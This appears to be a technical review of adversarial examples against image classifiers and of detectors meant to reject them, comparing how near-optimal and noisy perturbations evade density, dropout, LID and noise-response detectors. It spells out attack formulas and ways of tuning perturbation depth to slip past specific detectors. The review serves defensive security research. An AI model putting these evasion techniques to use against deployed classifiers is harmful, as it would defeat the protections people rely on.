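# Can adversarial detectors be secure against both noisy and near-optimal perturbations?

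## Adversarial perturbations, detectors and the universal threat

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The classifier is usually a neural network that sorts images into categories, and the alteration, called a perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first tried to build classifiers that would label such inputs correctly anyway, but had little success. By 2017 many of them had turned to the seemingly easier task of adding an adversarial detector, a second test meant to reject altered inputs before anyone acts on the classifier's answer.

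How good a detector has to be depends on the attacker one has in mind. Many papers run a handful of published attacks and report how many of the results the detector catches. A stricter standard, the universal threat, allows the attacker any method at all, including ones nobody has invented yet, as long as the perturbation stays under a stated size. Such an attacker may make a change barely big enough to flip the label, or a much bigger one, and a secure detector has to hold against both. (A "universal adversarial perturbation" is something else, a single change that works on many different images.)

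Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers, and most of it from three public datasets: MNIST (small greyscale images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour images of ten kinds of object) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). Attackers in other fields face different constraints; someone disguising malware, for example, has to keep the program working.

### Distance and the decision boundary

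A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one number for each greyscale pixel or three for each colour pixel. A 28 × 28 MNIST digit is therefore a point in a 784-dimensional space. For each point, the network computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the highest logit as the label. A final step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities. The labels divide the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface between regions, where two classes tie for the highest logit. An attacker wants to move the point across this boundary with only a small change to the image.

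Two measures of "far" are standard. The L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. The L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. In an image of four grey pixels, an attacker who shifts every pixel by 0.1 produces an L∞ distance of 0.1 and an L2 distance of √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2. If the attacker instead shifts only one pixel, by 0.2, both distances are 0.2. The two distances can differ much more in real images. A common limit for CIFAR-10 is an L∞ distance of 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps of brightness. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and changing each of them by the full 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.74.

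Changes of three per cent can matter because their effects add up across many inputs. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed this with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker changes every input by ε in the direction that raises the total, the total rises by ε × m × n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights and n is the number of inputs. With ε = 0.03, m = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the total rises by about 9.2. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Goodfellow and his colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

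### Attacks that spend a fixed budget

Attacks that use the network's gradients come in two families, which Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, call fixed-budget and minimum-norm. A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit ε, the perturbation budget, and tries to do as much damage as possible inside it. The simplest is Goodfellow's fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

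Here J is the loss, which grows as the network with parameters θ gets worse at giving image x its true label y. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that raises the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every pixel by the full ε in one step. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, one network that Goodfellow and colleagues tested got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

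Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many small steps where FGSM takes one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the attack computes a new gradient after each step. Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point within it. For an L∞ budget, this clips each pixel's change to at most ε. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better, and they called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They acknowledged that their experiments could not rule out isolated points with a much higher loss. The networks they tested had no detector,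 so the conjecture does not cover an attacker who must fool both a classifier and a detector.

### Attacks that look for the smallest change

A minimum-norm attack has no budget to spend. Its aim is the nearest point with a different label. For a linear classifier with two classes the answer is exact, and Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, built their method on it. Let the sign of f(x) = w·x + b decide the label. The shortest way to the boundary is straight at it:

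r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖²

For example, if a two-pixel image is x = (0.2, 0.1) and f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, then f(x) = −1 and the formula gives r = (0.12, 0.16), which has length 0.2 and moves the image exactly onto the boundary. A real network's boundary is curved, so DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. This usually takes fewer than three rounds. DeepFool then multiplies the whole perturbation by 1.02 to move the image just across the boundary.

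The resulting perturbations were smaller than FGSM's in L2 distance, by a factor of roughly three to five on small networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about 25 on GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier.

The other standard minimum-norm attack comes from Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The attacker picks a target class t and uses gradient descent to

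minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( max over i≠t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

The first term is the squared L2 distance from the original. In the second, Z(x′)ᵢ is the logit of class i, so the inner difference is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. It is positive while the attack is failing, zero on the boundary and negative once the target class has the highest logit. The constant c sets the balance between the terms. The attack finds it by binary search, because too small a value leaves the image's label unchanged and too large a value changes the image more than necessary.

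κ (kappa) decides where the push stops. Once the target leads by κ, the outer maximum sits at −κ and a bigger lead earns nothing, so the only thing left to improve is the distance. With κ = 0 the result lies just past the boundary. With a larger κ the search goes on until the target leads by that margin, deep inside the wrong class. In the two-pixel example, read f(x) as the target's lead. A lead of κ then takes a move of length (1 + κ)/5, which is 0.2 for κ = 0, 0.4 for κ = 1 and 0.8 for κ = 3. On real networks Carlini and Wagner varied κ from 0 to 40, and found that the higher it went, the more often an example made for one network also fooled a second network trained on different images.

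Finding the true minimum perturbation for a large network is computationally infeasible, so how close these attacks come to optimal can only be judged by comparing them with the best results from other attacks. DeepFool now compares poorly. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, its average L2 distance was 0.85, against 0.17 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that DeepFool moves towards the decision boundary from its current point, without any mechanism to pull the search back towards the original image.

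In the still harsher benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, an attack scores 100 only if it always matches the smallest perturbation found by any attack in the pool. On CIFAR-10, the better implementation of DeepFool scored 40.6 in L2 and 46.8 in L∞, among the five worst results under each distance. FGSM with a search for the smallest workable ε scored higher in L∞, at 62.9. With the same kind of search, APGD, a refinement of PGD designed for a fixed budget, scored 92.9 in L2 and 97.5 in L∞. An attack's family therefore doesn't reliably predict how small its perturbations will be. Four of the five classifiers had some defence, so the scores are weaker evidence about ordinary networks.

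### Size and depth

"Noisy" and "near-optimal" are working labels for perturbations at two ends of a range. A near-optimal perturbation is close to the smallest that changes the label. Huang, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Detection by Random Perturbations*, use the term this way for minimal-distortion attacks such as DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner. A noisy perturbation is much larger than the smallest, either because the method was crude or because the attacker wanted the network to be confident in its mistake. It may look like static, but it is not random. Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on images with random noise of the same size added, and FGSM still fooled those networks on 86% to 90% of images.

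A perturbation's size does not determine how far past the boundary it takes the image. In the two-pixel classifier, moving the image by (0.6, −0.1), a length of 0.61, raises f from −1 to only 0.4, because most of the movement is alongside the boundary. A move of the same length straight at the boundary would have raised f to about 2. The first perturbation is three times as large as it needed to be to cross the boundary, but it takes the image only slightly past it.

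Real attacks behave like this too. Carlini and Wagner ran FGSM with a randomly chosen target class and tried every value of ε. It reached the target for 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran FGSM without a target class, and on some networks it still failed for some images, however large they made ε. In other cases FGSM's results are deep inside the wrong class. The 97.6% confidence above came from a budget of 0.25, though the same budget gave 79.3% against a simpler classifier. A large ε is therefore weak evidence of where an attack's results ended up. With the Carlini-Wagner attack, the attacker controls the depth. Huang and colleagues measured an average confidence of 0.73 for their first set of such examples on CIFAR-10, then retuned the attack to produce a set at 0.97.

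In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They trace the idea to the first papers on the topic, which used tiny changes to study how unstable neural networks are, not to test their security. A real attacker who could make larger changes would use them to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

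In one of their own experiments, they attacked the vision system of a humanoid robot that had to tell 28 household objects apart. One version of the system rejected any image whose internal features lay far from those of the training images. This rule helped only against small perturbations. Larger ones moved the features in among those of the target class, where no distance rule could detect them, even though the image still looked nothing like the target. Small perturbations can be harder for other kinds of detector to catch, so testing a detector on only small or only large perturbations is not enough.

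### The requirement, stated exactly

The budget ε defines a ball around each image, and the attacker may choose any point in it. The ball contains both near-optimal and noisy perturbations when ε is comfortably larger than the smallest change that works, as it usually is. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner used an iterated gradient attack to flip labels with an average L∞ change of 0.0078. That is about two brightness levels, while the usual budget is eight.

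Mądry and colleagues set out what security over such a ball means for a plain classifier. Their condition covers every allowed perturbation, in contrast to a defence against specific known attacks. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, extends it to a classifier f that may also answer ⊥, meaning "rejected". The robust risk with detection at distance ε is

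R(f) = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε of 1{ f(x) ≠ y or f(x̂) ∉ {y, ⊥} } ]

Here x is an unaltered image with true label y, x̂ is any point within ε of it, and 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds and 0 if not. The system fails on an image if it misclassifies the unaltered version, or if it misclassifies some point within ε of it that the detector does not flag. Because of the maximum, one such point is enough for a failure. E averages over images. One minus this risk is the robust accuracy with detection, the share of images on which the system does not fail.

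The order of the two operations makes a large difference. Suppose a system handles 93 of 100 unaltered images correctly, and an evaluator tries three attacks on those 93. Each attack gets a wrong label past the detector on ten images, and no two attacks succeed on the same image. The failure rate averaged over attacks is 11%. If the evaluator first takes the worst case for each image, 30 of the 93 fail, and the robust accuracy with detection is at most 63%, since a fourth attack might break images that the first three could not.

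Under this definition, a detector that rejects everything has a robust accuracy of zero. It lets no adversarial example through, but it also rejects the unaltered images, and ⊥ is not the right label for any of them. Rejecting an altered image is never counted as an error, even if the alteration was harmless and the classifier would have labelled the image correctly. That leniency makes detection look easier than classification, but Tramèr proves that, computing time aside, the advantage is at most a factor of two in ε.

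Perturbations need a size limit, ε, small enough that the true label stays the same. Without one, an attacker who starts from a picture of a cat could submit a genuine photograph of a dog. The classifier would correctly label it "dog", but the formula would count this as a failure because the starting label was "cat". No detector could help, since nothing is wrong with the photograph. Much smaller perturbations can also change the true label. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues scaled up perturbations that had made a network read a handwritten 1 as a 7, and found that the enlarged versions could really change the digit. Goodfellow and colleagues defended an ε of 0.25 for MNIST on the ground that people can still read the digits without difficulty. However, Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure tracks human perception perfectly.

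### Scoring a detector

Papers on detectors seldom report robust accuracy with detection, and mostly use measures borrowed from medical and signal testing. A typical detector gives each input a suspicion score and rejects those above a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of adversarial examples that it rejects. Evaluators normally count only examples that fool the classifier, and the share of these that the detector misses is the bypass rate. The false-positive rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it wrongly rejects. Lowering the threshold raises both the true-positive and false-positive rates, so neither means much alone. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that two detectors needed a false-positive rate of 40% to catch 70% of attacks on CIFAR-10, which they regarded as a failure in itself.

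Many papers fix the false-positive rate, often at 5%, and report the true-positive rate at that point, as Huang and colleagues do. Even 5% can be high when adversarial inputs are rare. If ten inputs in 10,000 are adversarial, a detector at that setting rejects about 500 benign inputs and at most ten adversarial ones.

The AUC, or area under the curve, measures a detector's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial example gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A detector with a high AUC can still consistently miss some adversarial examples. If nine in ten adversarial examples score above every clean input and the remaining tenth score below every clean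 input, the AUC is 0.9, yet no threshold catches that tenth without rejecting all the clean inputs as well. An attacker who can work out what the missed examples have in common will produce only examples of that kind.

True-positive rate and AUC are both averages over the adversarial examples the evaluator happened to generate. They can show that a detector fails, but they could show that it meets the universal threat only if those examples covered the whole ball.

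### What the attacker knows

Any test with real attacks must also specify how much the attacker knows. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three levels in their study of detectors. A zero-knowledge attacker, also called oblivious or unaware, attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detector's design and parameters, and can mount an adaptive attack, which is built to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. Adaptive attacks defeated all ten detectors in the study. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and how it was trained, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. Such an attacker usually trains a substitute detector, attacks it, and hopes that the results transfer to the real one.

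A detector that fails against the zero-knowledge attacker also fails against the other two, who could run the same attack. For the same reason, a detector that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge should withstand one who knows less. Definitions vary a little between papers. In Huang and colleagues' paper, the adaptive attacker knows everything about the detector except the random numbers it will draw when the input arrives.

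Robust risk counts every bad point in the ball, whether or not an attacker could find it. This makes it stricter than a test against an attacker with perfect knowledge, because gradient descent can stall, or run on a poorly chosen loss function, and miss an adversarial example that exists. Mądry and colleagues would accept a weaker guarantee, security against any attacker who relies on gradients. They compare this to cryptography, where a cipher only needs to resist attackers with realistic computing power. But cryptographers have an agreed account of which problems are hard to compute, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning does not yet have a thorough one.

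## What detectors measure, and which perturbations each signal misses

A detector doesn't have the original image, so it cannot measure the perturbation directly. It has to find something unusual about the altered image or about how the classifier responds to it. Researchers proposed many such signals between 2017 and 2020. The ones below are now mostly of historical interest as defences. Attacks designed to evade the density and dropout detectors, for instance, defeated them within months. The signals still matter because much of the evidence that near-optimal and noisy perturbations leave different traces comes from this work.

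An adversarial example is shallow if it lies just past the decision boundary, and deep if it lies well inside the wrong class.

### A second network trained on attacked images

The most direct approach is to attack many images and train a network to tell the results from clean ones. Carlini and Wagner re-implemented two early versions. Grosse and colleagues added a class to the classifier, so a digit classifier with ten labels learns an eleventh meaning "adversarial". Gong and colleagues trained a separate yes-or-no network on the pixels.

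Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, trained a 32-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, then attacked every training image to get a dataset that was half clean and half adversarial. They froze the classifier and used this dataset to train a small detector network, which takes the activations of one of the classifier's layers and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. The attacks included FGSM, DeepFool and the basic iterative method (BIM), an early relative of PGD, and people could not see any of the perturbations. On an even mix of clean and attacked images, the detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%.

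Such a network learns the traces of the attack it was trained on. A detector trained on a large ε did badly when the same attack used a small ε, while one trained on a small ε did reasonably well on a large ε. Transfer between different attacks also worked better in one direction. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, a detector trained on FGSM was right only 61% of the time on L2 DeepFool examples, where guessing gives 50%, while one trained on L2 DeepFool was right 84% of the time on FGSM. Training on the subtlest attack does not reliably produce a detector that transfers, though, since on CIFAR-10 the detectors trained on DeepFool did poorly on the other attacks.

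In one ImageNet experiment by Metzen and colleagues, a detector trained on a subtle L2 version of BIM did no better than chance on that attack. A detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget was right 78% of the time on the subtle version, so the subtle attack did leave a detectable trace, which the first detector had failed to learn. Carlini and Wagner also had trouble training this kind of detector. Their best one caught 99% of examples from FGSM and from JSMA, an attack that makes large changes to a few pixels. Against the Carlini-Wagner attack, it caught 81% of examples and wrongly rejected 28% of clean images.

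Results were much better on MNIST, where the detectors of Grosse and Gong caught about 98% of new Carlini-Wagner examples after training on such examples. But while studying a different detector, by Hendrycks and Gimpel, Carlini and Wagner found that MNIST's border pixels make attacks easier to detect. The digits are centered, so the border pixels of a clean image are nearly always exactly zero, and ordinary attacks raise them slightly. On CIFAR-10, the Hendrycks-Gimpel test found no difference between clean and adversarial images. A second network trained as a detector could easily learn the same border pattern, so high scores on MNIST are weak evidence that a detector will work on photographs.

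### Density in the last hidden layer

In *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), Feinman, Curtin and colleagues looked for signals that did not depend on one particular attack. They started from the idea that the clean images of a class lie on a manifold, a thin region of the space of all images. A perturbation that changes the label without changing what the picture shows should push the image off this manifold.

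They looked for this displacement in the network's last hidden layer, where the classes are easier to separate than they are in the pixels. Write φ(x) for the list of activations that image x produces there. If the classifier labels the image t, the kernel density is

K(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σ over s in Xₜ of exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / b² )

Xₜ is the set of training images of class t, and the bandwidth b sets how quickly a training image's contribution fades with distance. With b = 1, a training image contributes 0.78 at distance 0.5 and 0.02 at distance 2. An image with few close neighbours in its supposed class gets a low density, and the detector rejects it.

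The minus sign is essential, but Carlini and Wagner print the formula without it. Their version would give the near image a contribution of 1.28 and the far one 54.6, so the most isolated inputs would look the most normal. The omission must be a misprint, since the detector they describe rejects inputs with low densities.

Feinman and colleagues distinguished three places where an adversarial example might lie. If it is far from the training images of the wrong class, its density is low and the detector catches it. If it is close to them and also close to the decision boundary, density helps little, but the classifier's answer should be unstable, so they added the dropout signal described below. If it is close to the wrong class's training images but far from the boundary, neither signal helps much. The larger perturbations in Biggio and Roli's robot experiment fit the third case.

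To see how depth affects the signals, Feinman and colleagues ran BIM in two ways. One version stopped as soon as the label changed, and the other ran for a fixed number of steps, well past the boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average L2 distance was 0.48 for the early-stopping version and 2.14 for the longer one. Density fell below that of the original image for 76.4% of the early-stopping examples and 98.8% of the long-running ones, so the deep examples were easier to detect by density. BIM probably overshot the middle of the wrong class, where they would have been harder to detect, and pushed the activations to values that no training image produces.

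The evidence conflicts for the very shallowest examples. Carlini and Wagner found the closest adversarial example they could for each CIFAR-10 test image. In 80% of cases it had a higher density than the original image, and they concluded that the detector cannot work on CIFAR-10. Feinman and colleagues had found lower density for 92.4% of their Carlini-Wagner examples. They used a version of the attack that changes as few pixels as possible, with a much larger average L2 distance of 2.70, which may explain part of the gap. But Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, used the L2 version and still measured an AUC of 0.91 for density on CIFAR-10. The classifiers also differed. Carlini and Wagner used a residual network with 91.5% accuracy, while the other two groups used simpler 12-layer networks with 83% to 85% accuracy.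 Whether shallow examples have higher or lower density than the original images clearly varies, but nobody has shown which of these differences is responsible.

### Disagreement under dropout

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of a network's units at each step. Normally the units all stay on once training is over. Feinman and colleagues kept dropout running, passed the same image through 50 randomly thinned versions of the network, and measured how much the predictions varied:

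U(x) = (1/T) · Σ ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖ (1/T) · Σ pᵢ ‖²

Here pᵢ is the vector of class probabilities on run i, and T is the number of runs. If every run gives (0.9, 0.1), then U is zero. If half the runs give (0.9, 0.1) and half give (0.1, 0.9), then U = 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. The predicted class of an image near the boundary changes easily when units drop out, so the image should have a high U.

This signal works well on shallow examples. When Carlini and Wagner ran their own attack without trying to evade the detector, the detector caught 75% of the results on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. It was one of the few signals that did better on CIFAR-10, the harder dataset, than on MNIST.

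Deep examples reverse the signal. On CIFAR-10, Feinman and colleagues found that U was higher than for the original image in 83.4% of early-stopping BIM examples but only 4.0% of long-running ones, so the deep examples nearly always produced less disagreement than their originals. Ma and colleagues also saw this reversal when they trained a dropout detector on FGSM examples and tested it on 50-step BIM examples. The AUC was 0.027, far below the 0.5 of guessing, because the detector ranked almost every deep example as less suspicious than the clean images. Ma and colleagues' explanation is that, so far from the boundary, the network gives the same answer even with half of its units missing.

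When Ma and colleagues trained the dropout detector on the deep examples themselves, its AUC rose to 0.97, so the detector can learn to recognize their unusually low U. A defender could therefore reject images at both extremes. But as an attacker pushes an image from just past the boundary to far beyond it, average disagreement falls from unusually high to unusually low, and an attacker who stops partway, where disagreement is ordinary, has an adversarial example that looks normal by this measure.

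Feinman and colleagues combined density and disagreement in one detector by using both as inputs to a logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 it had an AUC of 0.95 on the long-running BIM examples, where density is the strong signal, and 0.81 on the early-stopping ones. Each signal partly made up for the other's weaknesses, but the tests did not include attacks designed to evade both.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

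Ma and colleagues objected that density captures too little about an image's surroundings. They drew two points with the same number of neighbours and the same kernel density, one in the middle of its neighbours and one off to the side. The number of neighbours grows with distance at a different rate around each point. Doubling the radius doubles the number of neighbours along a line, quadruples it on a flat sheet, and multiplies it by eight in a solid. These factors are 2 raised to the power 1, 2 and 3, and the exponent is the dimension. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same idea around a single point, where the result need not be a whole number.

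In practice one estimates it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between the point and its k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) = −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹

If the four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the estimate is about 1.7. If they are at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, it is about 8.5. The estimate is high when the neighbours are all at similar distances, as they tend to be for a point that lies away from most of the data.

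Ma and colleagues expected adversarial examples to have a high LID because an attack can change every pixel freely, which moves the image out of the low-dimensional region of its class and among neighbours from several classes. To test an image, they drew 100 clean training images at random, recorded the activations of every layer, and estimated the image's LID at each layer from its nearest neighbours (20 for MNIST and CIFAR-10). They combined these estimates with a logistic regression trained on clean images, adversarial images and images with random noise of matching size. They labelled the noisy images as clean so that the detector would not reject every perturbed image.

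On CIFAR-10, the LID detector reached an AUC of 0.99 against the Carlini-Wagner attack, compared with 0.91 each for the density and dropout detectors. It also outperformed them on FGSM and both kinds of BIM. LID detected the long-running BIM examples most easily, with an AUC above 0.99, compared with about 0.83 for the early-stopping ones.

The Carlini-Wagner attack has a setting, κ, for the margin by which the target class must lead. Those tests used κ = 0, so the examples were as shallow as the attack could make them. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, repeated the experiment with larger values of κ. To favor the defender, they trained a separate detector for each κ on examples with exactly that value. They also trained one detector on a mix of all five values. The table gives the share of Carlini-Wagner examples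 that each detector caught on CIFAR-10.

| κ | Detector trained on the same κ | Detector trained on mixed κ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 65.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 40.4% | 41.7% |

The AUC also fell, from 0.99 to 0.83, so a badly placed threshold cannot fully explain the drop in the middle column. The pattern was less regular on MNIST, where detection fell from 58.6% at κ = 0 to 31.5% at κ = 30, then rose to 48.9% at κ = 40.

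The right-hand column is more surprising. Although the mixed training set had five times as many adversarial examples, the resulting detector lost half its power on the shallow ones and gained almost nothing on the deep ones. Lu and colleagues did not explain this. One possibility is that shallow and deep examples have different patterns of LID across the layers, and a logistic regression, which can only take a weighted sum, cannot put both on the same side of a line. A more flexible model might have done better.

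Shallow examples could get past the LID detector too. Lu and colleagues tested it with EAD, an attack that also penalises the sum of absolute pixel changes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixels. With the confidence setting κ = 0 and one way of choosing the best result, the detector caught only 42.9% of EAD examples on CIFAR-10, even though it had trained on the same attack. It caught 60.4% at κ = 10, so higher confidence made the examples easier to catch here.

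In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the classifier without trying to fool the LID detector. They sought adversarial examples with high confidence and a small L∞ distance. Changes of at most 0.015, less than four brightness levels, reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 2%. The detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of clean images. Athalye and colleagues wondered whether a large LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks.

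Ma's own results suggest that LID responds to the by-product, not only to depth. LID catches nearly all long-running BIM examples but misses most high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples, although both are deep. The obvious difference is that BIM keeps stepping whether or not the steps are still useful, while the Carlini-Wagner attack goes only as far as it must to reach the requested margin, so its examples can be deep without being crude. Athalye and colleagues also used a perturbation of only half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

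### Response to added noise

Huang and colleagues built their detector on the observation that clean images usually keep their label when someone adds a little random noise, while adversarial examples often lose theirs. The test goes as follows. Take the class c that the classifier assigns to image x, and add Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to every pixel. Record the relative drop in the score of class c:

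r = ( F(x)_c − F(x + η)_c ) / F(x)_c

The detector repeats this m times (50 in the paper's analysis), sorts the drops, and keeps 17 quantiles, from the 10% point to the 90% point. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, then uses these 17 numbers to classify the image as adversarial or not.

Clean images have to stay stable for this to work, so Huang and colleagues also retrained the protected network on noisy images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the detector caught 98.7% of Carlini-Wagner examples on CIFAR-10 with this retraining and about 77% without it.

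How well should the test work at different depths? Suppose the boundary is flat and the adversarial example lies at distance d beyond it. The noise moves the image in thousands of directions at once, but only the movement towards the boundary counts, and that movement is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ. One draw therefore crosses back with probability

q = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The chance that at least one of m draws crosses is 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ. If m is at least 1/q, this chance is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, which is the level that Huang and colleagues used. For σ = 0.1 the formula gives:

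| Distance past the boundary, d | d/σ | Chance that one draw crosses | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 15.9% | 7 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.3% | 44 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 0.13% | 741 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.003% | about 32,000 |

Doubling an adversarial example's distance from the decision boundary, from 0.2 to 0.4, multiplies the expected number of noise draws needed to push it back across by about 700. With 50 draws, an example at 0.4 has about one chance in 600 of being pushed back. So the test suits examples near the boundary and should fail on those far from it.

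The formula is only a rough guide to the detector. The top quantile is the 90% point, so one crossing in 50 draws does not affect it. Crossings directly affect the 17 numbers only when at least about a tenth of the draws cross, which requires d to be below about 1.3σ. But noise can also lower the score without changing the label, and these smaller drops affect the numbers too.

Huang and colleagues also assumed the worst case for the detector, in which d, the distance back to the boundary, equals the size of the perturbation. DeepFool's examples on CIFAR-10 had an average L2 size of 0.31, but its 2% overshoot leaves the image 0.006 past a flat boundary. With the σ of 0.05 that Huang and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, about 45% of noise draws would cross back. The detector caught 99.8% of these examples.

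When Huang and colleagues increased the size of the perturbations, detection stayed high up to an L2 distance of about 0.1 and then fell roughly linearly. The formula predicts a limit of 0.103 for σ = 0.05 and 50 draws. They also tested a detector trained on BIM against high-confidence Carlini-Wagner examples. It caught 95% of them when their average confidence was 0.73 and 83.7% when it was 0.97. This small drop came from examples that were not very far inside the wrong class. With ten classes, a confidence of 0.97 corresponds to a lead of between 3.5 and 5.7 logits over the runner-up, while the examples that LID detected poorly had leads of 10 to 40.

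A defender can raise σ to detect deeper examples, but more noise also makes the classifier worse on clean images. Making the networks robust to σ = 0.05 already reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, proved a harsher-looking result about random noise. They considered noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius R around a point, with a flat boundary at distance d. In n dimensions, the chance that a draw crosses is at most

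½ · (1 − d²/R²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image, n is 3,072, so even when R is five times d, the chance is at most 3 in 10²⁸. The number of draws needed grows exponentially with n.

Huang's formula does not contain n. This is consistent with the bound of Sutton and colleagues, because Huang's formula fixes the noise per pixel and the bound fixes the total length of the noise. Noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel has a total length of about σ√n, so it gets longer as images get larger. If R = σ√n, the bound is close to ½ · exp(−d²/2σ²) for large n, which no longer depends on n. The bound shrinks exponentially with image size only if the total length of the noise has to stay the same. Whether it does depends on how much noise the classifier can tolerate.

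Sutton and colleagues also tested the flat-boundary approximation experimentally. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, found a small adversarial perturbation for each image, and then drew 2,000 random perturbations of up to ten times its length. On a typical pair of classes, at least one random perturbation changed the label for about 41% of the vulnerable test images. Under their bound, the chance would be around 0.02% per image. Either the boundaries curve a lot over such distances, or the attack missed smaller adversarial perturbations. On two ImageNet classifiers with 1,000 classes, the same test changed the label for only 2.5% and 1.4% of vulnerable images. So random noise is an inefficient way to find a nearby boundary in large images, but the exact counts from the flat case, including those in the table above, can be far too pessimistic.

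### Sensitivity and pixel traces

The most direct comparison between the two kinds of perturbation comes from Li, Wang and Wu (2020), in *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*. One of their signals is input sensitivity, the length of the gradient of the classifier's loss, computed as if the predicted label were correct:

S(x) = ‖∇ₓ L(x, ŷ)‖₂

With two classes, if the predicted class leads by g logits, the loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵍ) and the sensitivity is ‖∇g‖/(1 + eᵍ), so for a fixed gradient length, sensitivity falls as the lead grows. In the two-pixel classifier f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2, the gradient of the lead has length 5, and the sensitivity at the boundary is 2.5. The original image (0.2, 0.1) has a lead of 1 for its own class and a sensitivity of 1.34. An adversarial example with a lead of 3 has a sensitivity of 0.24. A shallow adversarial example is therefore too sensitive compared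 with the original and a deep one too stable, the same reversal as with dropout.

For comparison, Li and colleagues trained a second detector on the raw pixels, as Gong and colleagues had done. The attacker knew nothing about either detector. DDN, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner minimize the perturbation's L2 norm, while FGSM and PGD keep its L∞ norm within a fixed limit. The numbers are AUCs, and the ImageNet columns cover a 20-class subset.

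| Attack | CIFAR-10, pixel network | CIFAR-10, sensitivity | ImageNet, pixel network | ImageNet, sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| PGD, any wrong label | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| PGD, chosen label | 1.00 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| DeepFool | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Carlini-Wagner, any wrong label | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
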